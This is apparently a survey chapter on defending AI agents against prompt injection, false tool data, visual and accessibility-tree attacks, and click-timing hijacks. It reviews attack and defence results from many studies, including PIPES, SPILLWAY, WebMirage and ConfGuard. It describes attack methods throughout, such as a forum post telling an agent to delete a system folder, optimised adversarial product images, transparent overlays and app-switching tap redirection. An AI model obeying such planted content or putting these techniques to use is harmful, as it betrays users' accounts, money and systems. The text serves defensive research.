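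For tools with stable fields, the developer writes these expectations in advance. Ordinary code checks numbers and other fixed-format values, which PIPES then uses as references when a language model assesses the free text. Emails and web pages can be about anything, so PIPES bases its expectations for them on the agent's task. If the agent opens an inbox to get a verification code from GitHub, the assessor checks that the email contains a code and comes from GitHub. The email program supplies the authenticated sender. In the experiments, PIPES removed a whole field value or a whole email if any part of it broke the rules.

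The tests used 195 attacks, in food delivery, in-store services, travel booking, shopping, GitHub and everyday errands. The attacker could rewrite one field and had ten attempts. After each failure it saw the agent's reasoning and, where there was a defence, the defence's reasoning and verdicts too. With Gemma 4 31B as the agent, the averages over the six areas were:

| Defence | Attack success | Usefulness without attacks |
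|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 90.6% |
| PromptArmor (removes planted instructions) | 33.7% | 91.2% |
| Action guardrail | 21.0% | 82.5% |
| DRIFT (plan, text filter and action checks) | 11.4% | 83.1% |
| PIPES | 2.3% | 92.5% |

Four of the 195 attacks got past PIPES, compared with 167 when there was no defence. The small rise in usefulness is probably noise, because three of the six areas had only 20 ordinary tasks each, so one task changes the score in those areas by five percentage points. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent, attack success fell from 21.6% to 1.1%.

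I read these numbers as good evidence that a model can recognise overreach, but weaker evidence of how it would fare against a determined attacker. PIPES's verdicts come from a model that reads the attacker's text, so the design doesn't make them invariant to that text. Gemma 4 31B served as both attacker and assessor, and stronger attackers did much better in the tests of role training. Ten attempts is also few compared with the hundreds in those tests.

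The 2.3% also depends on how the researchers chose the attacks. For the 135 attacks on delivery, in-store services and travel, they discarded any case in which content that belongs in the field could have justified the harmful action. This is a sensible way to isolate overreach, but the 2.3% is therefore little evidence of how agents would handle false content that does belong in the field, such as a restaurant's lies about its own food.

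### Taking the decision out of the model's hands

A program that reads an email's sender from the sender field can't take it from the body by mistake. *SPILLWAY* (Lim, Chang and Lee, 2026) bases a defence on this. Before the software turns a tool's result into text for the model, it copies addresses, account numbers and similar values from the fields that should contain them into an index. When the agent later tries to send something or pay someone, ordinary code looks up the recipient. The code allows the call if the user named the recipient, or if the recipient is in the index and appears in no free text. The software never copies an address from the body of an email into the index, however convincingly the attacker presents it.

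With SPILLWAY, agents sent nothing to an attacker's target in 2,847 attempts at AgentDojo's standard attack. The tests covered three models, two small and one from 2024. The agents completed 52.2% of ordinary tasks, compared with 54.0% without the defence. Lim and colleagues also replayed attacks from an attacking model trained with reinforcement learning, and 0.6% of them succeeded. None of these attacks was tuned to SPILLWAY.

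They did not test agent data injection either, but the design should stop an attacker from forging a recipient. It would not stop the fake maintainer's command or the fake transaction, because neither changes where the agent sends anything. An attacker might also exploit the rule about free text by mentioning a colleague's genuine address in an email, which could make the check reject that colleague as a recipient.

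Some legitimate tasks fail the lookup too. If the user wants a report sent to the address in the meeting notes, that address is in free text, as Bob's was in CaMeL's example. SPILLWAY handles some of these cases with fixed rules and sends the rest to a local model, which must find that the user both meant this recipient and asked for this action. In one test without SPILLWAY's text filter, that model approved a payment to the attacker's account when the user had said "pay the bill". The filter prevents this by removing the attacker's text and barring the model from approving any target in it, so the protection depends on how good the filter's rules are.

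Another option is to deliver the untrusted part separately or not at all. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) replaces untrusted parts of a web page with placeholders such as "user comment" or "advertisement", so the agent sees the layout but not the untrusted text. This keeps a fake button in a review from reaching the agent, but tasks such as summarising the reviews still require a model to read them. For those tasks, a designer can still limit the damage by having code fetch the sender, rating or price directly and giving the model only the text that needs interpretation. If CaMeL's quarantined model had received only the email's body, with no questions about who sent it, a fake sender would have had much less effect.

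The same approach works for the noodles. If the user wants the highest-rated restaurant, code can sort the list by the rating field without reading the tags. The model then only has to judge which dishes are mild.

### Labels that the model reads and ignores

It would be simpler to leave everything in one place and tell the model where each part came from. The evidence for this is poor. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Standing, Not Truth*, tested it on agents that choose between two software packages. The publisher of the worse package added a false sentence to its own description, saying for example that the rival package was no longer under development. They then tried several remedies on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite:

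| What the agent sees | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|
| Descriptions with no label | 72 of 72 |
| Each description labelled as its publisher's statement | 72 of 72 |
| The same, with a warning that nobody has checked statements about other packages | 51 of 72 |
| The false sentence marked as unverified and not to be relied on | 3 of 72 |
| The false sentence removed | 0 of 72 |

The model would repeat that the publisher had made the claim, then reason as though it were established. In the three cases where the attack worked despite the strongest label, the agent mistook the disclaimer for a warning from the registry about the honest package. In a separate test, Louck and colleagues attached a valid digital signature to the description. The attack still worked in 69 of 72 cases, and in half of the replies the model cited the signature as a reason to believe the claim.

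Two smaller results agree. Bronder (2026), in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, planted a wrong answer in a record that Claude Opus 5 looked up. The model gave that answer in 14 of 24 trials, and in 15 of 24 when the record carried extra details, including a label marking it as unchecked. The extra details also made the model less likely to use correct records. *WebMCP-Phalanx* (2026), a study of agents built into browsers, found that trust labels barely changed attack success. It reports a slight increase for attacks hidden in tool descriptions, because the labels had marked the malicious tools as trusted.

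Labels are more useful when software enforces them. *Agentic AI Defense* (Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues, 2026) considers instructions hidden in the pixels of an image, such as a logo in an email signature, which become readable only when a tool decodes them. The paper's system immediately labels the decoded text as untrusted and signs the label with a key that the agents never see. It also keeps its own record of which data has reached each agent, because a hijacked agent could otherwise present the valid label of some harmless value. When an agent tries to send an email or export secrets, the system checks this record and blocks the call if untrusted text has influenced it. In a test with 24 payloads, the defence stopped every attack, all of which had succeeded without it.

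That is a small test of a simple rule. The rule restricts an agent after it reads untrusted text, much as FIDES's labels do, unless someone clears it. The defence also requires that every tool call pass through the layer that handles them and that the layer's key stay secret.

### Who may say what about whom

Even a strictly enforced origin label wouldn't catch the false sentence about the rival package, because the label is correct. The publisher did write the description, and the agent needs descriptions to choose a package. Louck and colleagues ran CaMeL on this task with three policies. The strict policy blocked the agent from choosing any package, and the other two stopped no attacks.

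They propose checking instead whether the speaker is entitled to make the claim, which they call standing. Let $s$ be the party making a claim, $u$ the party it is about, $p$ the kind of claim, and $A(p)$ the set of parties that the platform recognises as authorities on claims of that kind. The claim is admissible if

$$s = u \quad \text{or} \quad s \in A(p).$$

A publisher may therefore describe its own package but may not declare a competitor's package dead, even if the claim is true. Access-control programs have used such rules for decades, but they start from statements whose speaker and subject are known. Here, the registry identifies the speaker, but a language model first has to extract the claims from advertising prose.

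Across thirteen other models, the false sentence changed 50.7% of decisions in the attacker's favour. The rate ranged from 0 of 24 for GPT-5.5 to 63 of 72 for Mistral Nemo, and was 10 of 24 for Claude Opus 5. In 10.3% of the successful attacks, the decision still favoured the attacker after the false sentence was removed. Some of those decisions were the models' own mistakes, since 6.6% still favoured the attacker after the whole description was removed.

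The check seems to cause honest publishers little trouble, since it flagged only six of 645 ordinary pairs of listings. But two extraction models, run on nearly the same pairs, agreed on only two of the eight entries that either one flagged, so a publisher could reasonably complain that the verdicts are somewhat arbitrary. Attackers who knew how the check worked got 27 of 30 sentence patterns past it, mostly by hinting. These hints were usually too vague to persuade the agent and changed only 6 of 348 decisions.

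The rule can also block true warnings. If one package's maintainer reports a security hole in another package, the check removes the warning unless the platform has recognised that maintainer as an authority. Somebody has to draw up the lists of authorities and settle disputes about them. Louck and colleagues acknowledge that their check moves trust without removing it. Instead of relying on whatever a publisher writes, the agent relies on the registry's record of who published what, the list of authorities, and the model that extracts the claims. I think this is a good trade, because a stranger can't edit the first two and a platform can audit them.

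### False claims within a source's authority

Suppose Attacker Noodles leaves ratings alone but tags its very hot noodles as mild. The tag is in the right field, and restaurants are supposed to describe their own food. Exact parsing reads the tag correctly, and an origin label names the restaurant as its author. Kariyappa and colleagues acknowledge that PIPES lets such a claim through unless it conflicts with a higher-ranking source. Standing also admits it, because the restaurant is speaking about itself.

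This is a large gap for agents that shop or choose software, because they mostly read sellers' descriptions of their own products. Louck and colleagues note that the strongest published attack on how agents choose tools, ToolHijacker, is an optimised description of the attacker's own tool. Their check does not cover it. One attack also still worked after a false sentence was removed, because the publisher had added another sentence praising its own package.

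The refund agent has the same difficulty with the customer who says the kettle arrived cracked. The customer is a proper source for that claim, and perhaps the only witness. The shop can check the claim independently, for example by inspecting the returned kettle, or limit how much it refunds on a customer's word alone. Bronder's study gives some support for independent checks. When Claude Opus 5 had a tool that returned the correct answer, it used the tool in all 144 conversations and never adopted the planted answer. But that run also changed the instructions, and the tool was always right.

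A real checking tool reports what somebody has recorded, and an attacker may be able to influence that too. The platform's rating field is the authoritative source for ratings, but customers supply them, and a restaurant can pay people to pose as customers. This costs the restaurant more than editing a tag, but the resulting 4.9 appears in the correct field, from the correct source, and passes every check described here.

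## Page structure, screenshots and the delay before acting

An agent that uses a browser or a desktop can usually view a page as a screenshot or read its underlying structure. Fake cookie notices and altered adverts work through the screenshot, so a designer might have the agent read the structure instead. This stops attacks that exist only in an image, but whoever writes the page also writes most of its structure. With either method, the agent also can't tell what the page will look like when it clicks a few seconds later.

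### Three views of one page

The page source is the HTML that a site sends. The browser turns it into a list of elements, which scripts on the page can keep changing. A screenshot is the picture the browser draws from that list. The browser also produces an accessibility tree, a text description of the interface for assistive software such as screen readers. It gives each element's role, name and state, for example a button called "Place order" that is disabled. Desktop and phone operating systems produce similar trees for their applications.

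*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) points out that a link's destination is in the HTML but not in the screenshot. The tree, however, contains little information about what a photograph shows. Many agents therefore get both a screenshot and a tree.

The browser computes the tree but copies the names in it from the page, so the tree is not a trusted channel. The site's developers write the button labels, including some that only assistive software reads, and users write the comments and reviews. *DoomArena* (2025), a framework for testing agents, includes a pop-up attack whose hidden text imitates the tree's format, similar to the forged button numbers in the fake product review. An agent that reads only the tree is therefore unaffected by changes to an image's pixels, but text written by an attacker can still influence it.

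### Text attacks with and without the tree

*RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones et al., 2025) tested agents on copies of a forum, a chat service and a file-sharing site, where the attacker could write only in places open to ordinary users. In one case, the user asks the agent to install a software package by following a forum post, in which the attacker has written that the agent must first delete a system folder. Each of the 864 cases ran three times, and an attack counted as successful if it worked in any run.

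In each cell below, the first figure is for the screenshot alone and the second for the screenshot with the tree. "CUA" marks the versions of Claude built for computer use.

| Agent | Attack success | Attacks attempted | User's tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41.4% → 33.0% | 64.3% → 48.8% | 96.8% → 96.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 39.3% → 33.5% | 59.0% → 46.5% | 98.2% → 95.8% |
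| GPT-4o | 66.2% → 54.2% | 92.5% → 79.2% | 80.0% → 76.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet CUA | 31.2% → 16.4% | 74.4% → 58.7% | 77.2% → 66.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet CUA | 42.9% → 38.7% | 64.4% → 53.8% | 96.2% → 84.4% |
| Operator, approving everything | 30.9% → 20.7% | 47.8% → 33.8% | not reported |
| Operator, stopping to ask | 7.6% → 8.5% | 14.1% → 11.7% | 76.8% → 60.6% |

Adding the tree seems to have helped these models. Attack success fell by 4 to 15 percentage points for six of the seven agents, and the rise for the seventh, Operator, is small enough to be noise. The attacker's sentence was already in the screenshot and the tree supplied a second copy, so the improvement didn't come from closing a channel.

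Liao and colleagues suggest that models recognise a planted instruction more easily when they read it as text, but their own test of detectors gives this only mixed support. When language models searched 50 of the attacked pages for planted instructions, GPT-4.1 found 28% of them in the trees and 2% in the screenshots, but GPT-4o found 8% in the trees and 30% in the screenshots. Part of the fall may also have happened because agents using the tree got less done, harmful or not. The three specialised agents that have completion figures finished 11 to 16 percentage points fewer of the user's own tasks with the tree.

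That loss of usefulness may have been limited to older models. In *ProjGuard* (2026), a paper on monitoring computer-use agents, GPT-5.2 completed 59.0% of tasks with or without the tree, and Claude Opus 4.5 improved from 61.5% to 68.0% with it. These figures don't measure how well the agents resist attacks.

*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests agents that normally read only the tree. The attacker plants persuasive text with a button or link in a field that users can edit, and the attack succeeds if the agent clicks the button or link once. Across six models, the attacks worked in 25% of runs, from 13% for GPT-5 to 43% for DeepSeek-R1, so reading only the tree doesn't stop them.

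To test whether the choice of view mattered, they ran Gemini 2.5 Flash on a copy of Google Calendar. Attacks succeeded in 9 of 104 runs with the tree alone (8.7%) and in 11 of 105 with the tree and a screenshot (10.5%). The difference isn't statistically significant, but the test was small, and the counts are compatible with anything from a decrease of about 6 percentage points to an increase of about 10 when the screenshot is added. That range includes effects as large as several in the table above. The agent also completed the user's task only about a tenth of the time in either condition, so these results are a poor guide to how more capable agents would behave.

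The two comparisons don't contradict each other. Liao and colleagues added a tree to a screenshot, and Korgul and colleagues did the reverse. Neither paper gives figures comparing a screenshot alone with a tree alone. Both measure how well a model handles planted text, which appears in either format, so they leave open what happens when the attack is in the pixels.

### An altered image beside an accurate tree

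*Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests that case with an attack called WebMirage. The attacker controls one picture on a page, such as a product photo, but cannot change the page's code or text. The agent gets a screenshot and the usual numbered list of elements.

The attacker can't know in advance where the picture will appear, which products will surround it or which number the agent's software will give it. The attack therefore optimises the picture over many rearranged versions of the page:

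$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{k,z}\big[L(I(v+\delta, k, z),\, C_{k,z},\, y_{k,z})\big].$$

Here $v$ is the original picture, $\delta$ is the change to its pixels, $k$ is its position and $z$ is the set of competing pictures. The screenshot that results is $I$, the list of elements is $C_{k,z}$, and $y_{k,z}$ is the command that clicks the attacker's product on that version of the page. The loss $L$ is small when the model gives that command a high probability. Each colour value may change by at most 16 steps out of 255.

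An agent given a screenshot and an accessibility tree clicked the attacker's product in 96.2% of 540 shopping tasks. Without the attack, it had never chosen that product. The tree was accurate, but it listed several products that suited the request, and the altered picture swayed the agent's choice among them.

This also explains why a consistency check barely helped. In the check, a separate model captions the pictures, and the captions are compared with the agent's own reading of them. Averaged over all the agents tested, it lowered attack success from 91.9% to 90.5%. A rug altered in this way can still look like a rug to both models, so the caption and the agent's reading may match.

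The attack is seriously limited because the attacker needs the model's weights to compute the picture. A picture made for one model worked 81% to 94% of the time on closely related models, but only 5% to 24% of the time on models from other families. All the targets were open models that leading systems have long overtaken.

Dropping the screenshot would remove most of this attack, but the agent could no longer pick a rug by its pattern. Some of the picture's content may also still reach the agent through captions. The agents in the shopping test had captions from another model inserted in their trees, and Han and colleagues describe an earlier attack that alters a picture to control its caption.

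### When one author supplies every view

An app's publisher can write everything an agent sees in the app, while an outsider with one picture can corrupt only part of it. In *When Agents See Differently*, Li, Geng and colleagues (2026) modified 13 Android apps so that agents would tap a decoy button that users were unlikely to notice.

For agents that read the accessibility tree, the attacker added a tiny control with a persuasive label, or put "LOCKED:" in front of the label of the button the agent should have used. For agents that read screenshots, the attacker placed the decoy under the phone's camera cutout, where the screenshot contains pixels that the user can't see. Next to the decoy were messages in a colour almost identical to the background, such as one saying that sharing was locked until someone tapped OK. The text stayed fixed after release and had to work on requests the attacker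 had never seen.

On the benchmark's original tasks, agents that read only text tapped the decoy in 33% to 98% of tasks, depending on the agent and model. The agent that reads only screenshots tapped it in 81% to 84%, and the agent that reads both tapped it in 75% to 91%, so having both views gave no visible protection. The models were small or old. The decoy did no harm, but a malicious one could lead the agent anywhere it has permission to go.

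The user is a poor check here too, because they see yet another version of the page. When Li and colleagues showed 186 people a screenshot, none noticed the faint text, and 37% still couldn't see it after being told where to look.

Comparing views therefore helps only if the attacker can't write to all of them. Suppose an agent accepts a total only when the screenshot and the page structure agree. Someone who controls a picture can make the screenshot show $40, but the structure will still contain $80, so the check will fail. The site's owner can write $40 in both, so the check will pass, and the agent may be more confident than if it had looked at only one view. Coordinated views can also make an attack more persuasive. CrossInject, an attack from *Manipulating Multimodal Agents via Cross-Modal Prompt Injection* (2025), plants matching signals in images and text. The survey *Agentic AI Security*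 (2025) reports that this raised effectiveness by at least 30.1%.

CaMeL-NOVA's page-structure check failed in this way against adverts with their own code. A designer gets more from checking facts that the browser establishes itself, such as the current site's address or the address where a form will send its data. A page's author can give a button a misleading name but can't make the browser report a false destination for the request.

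### A correct observation and a wrong click

An agent's view of a page can be accurate when captured but out of date by the time the agent acts. This is a time-of-check to time-of-use failure, in which a program checks something correctly and then acts on it after it has changed. The customer who collected a refund by phone before the agent paid exploited such a failure. Agents that operate screens are especially prone to it because the page can change during the several seconds a model needs to choose a click.

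Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, define the failure for browsers. Let $s_c$ be the state of the page when the agent looks and $s_u$ its state when the agent acts. Let $\text{Bind}(a, s)$ be the element or value to which action $a$ refers in state $s$. The agent is vulnerable when

$$s_c \neq s_u \quad \text{and} \quad \text{Bind}(a, s_c) \neq \text{Bind}(a, s_u).$$

Most changes on a page satisfy only the first condition. A clock ticks or an advert rotates, and the click still lands on the right button. The second condition holds when an overlay slides over the button, or when the price rises after the agent has decided it is within budget. This can happen without an attacker, as on the Forbes homepage, where a late-loading advert can cover the spot the agent was about to click.

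In *Mind the Gap*, Qian, Qian and colleagues (2026) turned this into an attack on Android. A user asks the agent to write something down in a notes app. While the agent is deciding to tap the button for a new note, the malicious notes app brings a shopping app to the front, with its purchase button in the same place. The agent then taps that button and buys something. The notes app needs no sensitive permissions to do this, because Android lets apps open one another.

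Redirecting a single tap in this way worked every time on six agents. The delay between looking and acting ranged from 4.2 to 15.4 seconds, and Qian and colleagues say it occurs whether an agent uses screenshots or accessibility trees. Safety measures that make the agent think longer give the attacker more time.

In this attack, the agent reads an accurate screen and makes a sensible choice, so training it to resist planted instructions can't help.

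### A hidden window and a transparent layer

*Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (Xu, 2026) measured the delay on ten desktop tasks with Claude Opus 4.6. It averaged 6.5 seconds and was never below 3.2. Xu then tried three kinds of attack, each starting one second after the agent's screenshot.

The attacker needs to run code in the user's desktop session with the user's ordinary privileges, which could be done through a malicious application, browser extension or software library. This is a strong assumption, because such code could already read the user's files without an agent. The attack adds the ability to trigger a click in a session where the user is logged in and has told the agent to buy something. The attackers in Jiang's browser study need only a website that the agent visits.

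The defence is called PUSV. It takes a second screenshot just before the click and compares it with the first:

| What changes after the screenshot | Successful attacks, no defence | With PUSV |
|---|---|---|
| A warning fills the whole screen | 30 of 45 | 0 of 45 |
| A hidden window rises over the "Place Order" button | 45 of 45 | 0 of 45 |
| A transparent layer on the page becomes active | 45 of 45 | 44 of 45 |

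The page-change attack puts a transparent layer over the checkout page. When the agent clicks "Place Order", the layer catches the click and sends the form to the attacker's address. This worked in all 15 trials of each of three tasks, but the tasks all used the same test checkout page, so the result doesn't show how many real sites the attack would work on. It also succeeded in 91% of trials with GPT-4o and in all trials with Qwen3.6-plus. The hidden window was more sensitive to the exact click position. Xu had placed it where Claude clicks, and Qwen clicked a few pixels below it every time.

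PUSV cancels the click if the area around the target looks different, if more than 0.2% of the rest of the screen has changed, or if a new window has a suspicious title. The check takes under a tenth of a second. The transparent layer changes no pixels and opens no window, so PUSV missed it in all but one trial, which it stopped only because of an unrelated animation.

The delay isn't essential to this attack. A screenshot taken after the layer became active would have looked the same, and an agent relying on it would have clicked just as readily, because a screenshot of a button doesn't show what the button does.

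False alarms may also be a bigger problem than the tests suggest. None occurred in 30 ordinary checks, but the true rate could still be as high as about 10%. On the study's 1920 by 1080 screen, 0.2% is a patch of roughly 64 by 64 pixels. A video or a rotating advert would constantly change an area larger than that.

### Checking again before the click

Jiang and colleagues' monitor tracks the page structure instead of the pixels, recording changes to elements and layout between the agent's observation and its action. If anything relevant has changed, the monitor cancels the action and tells the user. This should catch a transparent layer that becomes active during the delay. It wouldn't catch a layer that was active before the agent looked, because nothing would have changed, and a monitor inside the browser can't detect another application's window on top of it. Xu proposes a similar addition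 to PUSV but hasn't tested it.

*Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026) describes a watcher that checks for more specific changes, such as whether something now covers the target or the button looks disabled. It compares the old and new screens while the agent is reasoning, just before the action and afterwards. These checks could help distinguish a rotating advert from a covered button. The comparison after the action can reveal that a click went wrong, but it comes too late to stop a payment.

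Rechecking adds little overhead and, according to Jiang and colleagues, cuts the time an attacker has to act from seconds to around a hundred milliseconds. That should prevent most accidents, and it defeats attackers who rely on a long delay. But a script on the page can still react within a hundred milliseconds, perhaps when the pointer arrives over the button.

Operating systems solved the same problem for files by making the check and the use a single operation, or by holding on to the file itself instead of its name. Browsers have no equivalent, since an agent can't freeze a page while choosing an action. Clicking an element instead of a screen position helps somewhat, because an overlay is less likely to receive the click, but the page can still change what that element does.

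A check on the outgoing request, as in COBRA, could block the transparent layer from sending the order form to a different address, even though both screenshots were identical. To guard against a last-moment price change, the agent could send its maximum price with the order. The shop's server would then check the current price and take the order in one step, refusing the sale if the price is above the limit. This protects the user from bad timing and from third parties, but not from a dishonest shop, which can ignore the limit.

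## A maintenance agent checked against sensor readings

No attacker can change the physical laws that govern how a machine wears out, whereas the author of a web page can change its prices and buttons. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) uses those laws to check an agent that schedules maintenance. Its main tests use NASA's simulated data on jet engines. A neural network, the predictor, takes the sensor readings from an engine's last 30 cycles of use and estimates how many more cycles the engine will last, up to a cap of 125. A language model, the planner, uses this estimate and passages from maintenance manuals to write a work order.

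ConfGuard protects one part of the order, its urgency, which can be "maintain now", "inspect" or "no action". An attacker can do harm by raising or lowering it. Arunkumar and colleagues assume that an unnecessary job costs $200 plus downtime and a missed failure costs $50,000. Basak, Rathore and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Adversarial Attack on Deep Learning Based Prognostics*, point out that a missed failure can also lead to deaths.

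The attacker can plant passages in the manuals for the planner to read, and can change each sensor reading by a small, limited amount. Planted text never enters the predictor, so it can't alter the estimate, but a false reading alters the estimate and everything computed from it. The sensor feed is therefore a trusted channel against an attacker who can only edit documents, but not against one who can tamper with the readings.

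### Conformal intervals

ConfGuard puts an interval around each estimate using conformal prediction, which turns a model's past errors into a margin for its new predictions. In the version that Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, introduce first, developers train a model $f$ on some of their data and then measure its errors, $|y_i - f(x_i)|$, on $n$ further examples, the calibration data. To contain the truth at a rate of at least $1-\alpha$, they take as their margin $\hat q$ the $\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$-th smallest error:

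$$I(x) = [f(x) - \hat q,\; f(x) + \hat q], \qquad P(y \in I(x)) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

With 99 calibration examples and a target of 90%, $\hat q$ is the 90th smallest error. A new example's error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the smallest 90. This holds even for a poor model, but its interval will be wide. On the NASA engines, $\hat q$ is 27.9 cycles.

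The argument assumes exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the new example in among the calibration examples would not change any probabilities. An attacker who alters the new reading breaks this assumption. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, show that the coverage then falls by at most

$$\frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_{TV}(Z, Z^i),$$

where $Z$ is the calibration data followed by the new example, $Z^i$ is the same sequence with the new example and the $i$-th one swapped, and $d_{TV}$ measures from 0 to 1 how much their distributions differ. This is reassuring when conditions drift slowly. A deliberate attack can push the distances close to 1, and the bound then allows the coverage to fall to zero.

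Other researchers have tried to restore the guarantee. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (Qian and Xing, 2025) calibrates on deliberately attacked examples, which keeps coverage near its target for a range of attack strengths. Calibrating on stronger attacks moves that range upwards without widening it. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (Jeary, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) recovers the guarantee with tools that verify how a neural network behaves under small changes to its input. For network intrusion detection, *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) aims for an exact guarantee by scoring only features that the attacker can't change. This wouldn't work for ConfGuard, because its attacker can alter every sensor in the window.

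Arunkumar and colleagues do not repair the broken guarantee. While the agent runs, they use the interval only as a fixed-width margin and look for signs of an attack by other means.

### Two checks

Any engine with an estimate below 27.9 cycles has an interval that extends below zero. A simple check that the interval stays within the possible range, from 0 to 125 cycles, would therefore have to tolerate an overshoot of 24.5 cycles to avoid constant false alarms. It would also miss the most damaging attack, raising a failing engine's estimate, because that moves the interval away from zero and makes it look more plausible.

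ConfGuard therefore compares each estimate with the engine's own history. Remaining life never rises, and below the cap it falls by exactly one cycle per cycle of use. The monitor takes the last 30 estimates it accepted for the engine, subtracts the cycles that have passed since each one, and uses the median as the expected value. Let $A^{\downarrow}$ be this value and $A^{\uparrow}$ a version that allows an engine near the cap to have stayed there. With $\ell$ as the interval's lower end, the score is

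$$s = \max(-\ell,\; A^{\downarrow} - f(x),\; f(x) - A^{\uparrow},\; 0).$$

The terms measure how far the interval extends below zero, how much too fast the estimate fell, and how much it rose. If any of them exceeds its tolerance, ConfGuard leaves the estimate out of the history and escalates the case to a person before the planner runs.

The operator sets the average share of an engine's windows that the monitor may escalate when there is no attack. The tests used 5%. Arunkumar and colleagues set the tolerances from whole engines' records. Treating each window separately doesn't work, because one rejection leaves the history out of date and can cause a run of further rejections. With a history of only five estimates, that method escalated 14% of ordinary windows. Calibrating on whole engines requires at least 19 engines, and the engines in service have to resemble them.

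The second check comes after the planner and compares its recommendation with a fixed reference policy:

- Maintain now if the interval's lower end is below 25 cycles.
- Take no action if the lower end is above 60.
- Inspect in all other cases.

The paper states the first rule using the upper end of the interval. With a margin of 27.9 cycles, that rule would require maintenance only if the estimate were negative, and the reported results fit a rule that uses the lower end. If the planner's recommendation differs from the policy, the planner gets one more attempt with a restricted set of actions, and a second mismatch goes to a person.

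### One engine under three attacks

In an example from the paper, the predictor estimates that an engine has 70 cycles left, with an interval from 42.1 to 97.9, so the policy calls for an inspection. A planted passage cites a manufacturer's bulletin and includes an instruction to schedule immediate replacement. The planner orders immediate maintenance and accurately reports the estimate of 70. A check on the number alone would pass this order, since 70 lies inside the interval. ConfGuard rejects it because the policy calls for an inspection.

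Now suppose the attacker tampers with the sensors instead, and the engine's history also points to 70 cycles. The sensor attack in the tests lowers estimates by 65 cycles on average, which would bring this one down to about 5. The interval then extends 23 cycles below zero, so the simple range check passes the estimate and the agent orders maintenance. The history check escalates the estimate because, judging from the paper's figures, the check allows a sudden fall of only about 20 cycles.

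An attacker who knew the tolerance would lower the estimate by 19 cycles, from 70 to 51. This change would pass the history check and bring the interval's lower end down to 23.1, so the policy would call for immediate maintenance. The planner would choose the same action, and the order would pass both checks. On an engine with an estimate of 100, the same reduction would lead only to an inspection.

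### Results with a fixed attacker

Arunkumar and colleagues tested the whole system with Qwen3-14B, a small open model, as the planner. The sensor attack adds one precomputed pattern to every window. Earlier researchers had used this kind of attack on image classifiers, and Basak and colleagues adapted it to predictions of remaining life. It requires no access to live data once the attacker has the pattern. "Wrong details" in the table means a false part number, technician's certificate or service date:

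| Set-up | Text attack: wrong urgency | Text attack: wrong details | Sensor attack | Both channels | Escalated without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning in the prompt only | 29% | 18% | 54% | 67% | none |
| Provenance monitor (tracks where values came from) | 29% | 0% | 54% | 67% | 0% |
| History check only | 26% | 16% | 8% | 9% | 8% |
| Policy check only | 0% | 18% | 88% | 88% | 0% |
| Both checks | 0% | 16% | 12% | 12% | 8% |
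| Both checks and provenance monitor | 0% | 0% | 12% | 12% | 8% |

Arunkumar and colleagues stress that the 0% for urgency follows from the design. They define a successful text attack as one that makes the order differ from the policy, and the policy check rejects every such order. The 300 attacked cases therefore tested only whether the software implements the check correctly.

This protection works by taking the decision away from the language model. Even without an attack, the planner departed from the policy in 41% of cases, mostly by recommending an inspection, and the check overruled it. A genuine bulletin ordering an urgent replacement would have no more effect than a forged one, so the operator needs another way to act on real recalls. The planner still chooses the parts, the technician and the date, which the policy check doesn't cover. The provenance monitor covers them, but it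 and the history check together escalated only 24% of the cases in which an attacker had tampered with them.

When the readings were false, the policy check alone made the results worse. The false estimates called for immediate maintenance in every attacked case, but the planner cautiously recommended an inspection in 102 of 300. The check rejected these harmless answers because they didn't match the false estimates, and the planner then ordered maintenance on its second attempt. The provenance monitor didn't help because the false estimate came from the proper source through the proper tool.

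### An attacker who knows the thresholds

A separate test left out the planner and assumed that the agent always follows the policy. It measured how often an attacker could trigger immediate maintenance on a healthy engine, first with the fixed pattern and then with one attempt tailored to the defence:

| Defence | Escalated without attack | Fixed pattern | Tailored attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 70.2% | not tested |
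| Predictor trained on attacked readings | not applicable | 3.7% | 48.5% |
| Escalate when the estimate is unusually uncertain | 5.0% | 23.5% | 92.5% |
| Escalate when readings look statistically unusual | 1.9% | 0.0% | 50.4% |
| Range check | 0.4% | not reported | 52.9% |
| History check | 2.7% | 0.6% | 4.6% |

The anomaly detector caught every fixed-pattern attack, but a tailored attack got past it about half the time. Its threshold limits a statistical score, which an attacker can keep low while moving the estimate a long way. The history check limits how far the estimate itself can move, so its designers can calculate in advance how far an attacker can shift it in one step. The 4.6% figure is cautious because it assumes the attacker can move the estimate to any value within 65 cycles.

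The history check also stopped every one-step attempt to make a failing engine look healthy, while 15.1% of these attempts succeeded against the range check. These results come from the easiest data set, which has a single operating condition. The history check missed 9.9% of such attempts on engines with six operating conditions and 18.3% on real data from a compressor in Porto's metro.

### What has to stay out of reach

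All these results assume that the attacker can't alter the predictor, the calibration data, the thresholds, the physical limits, the reference policy or the monitor's code. Someone who could add large errors to the calibration data, for instance, would widen the margin and the tolerances without touching the monitor. Arunkumar and colleagues therefore propose running the monitor in the plant's control systems, separate from the agent. Those systems also need protection. In *PLCBench* (2026), language-model agents given network access to real industrial controllers in a laboratory sometimes caused lasting physical effects.

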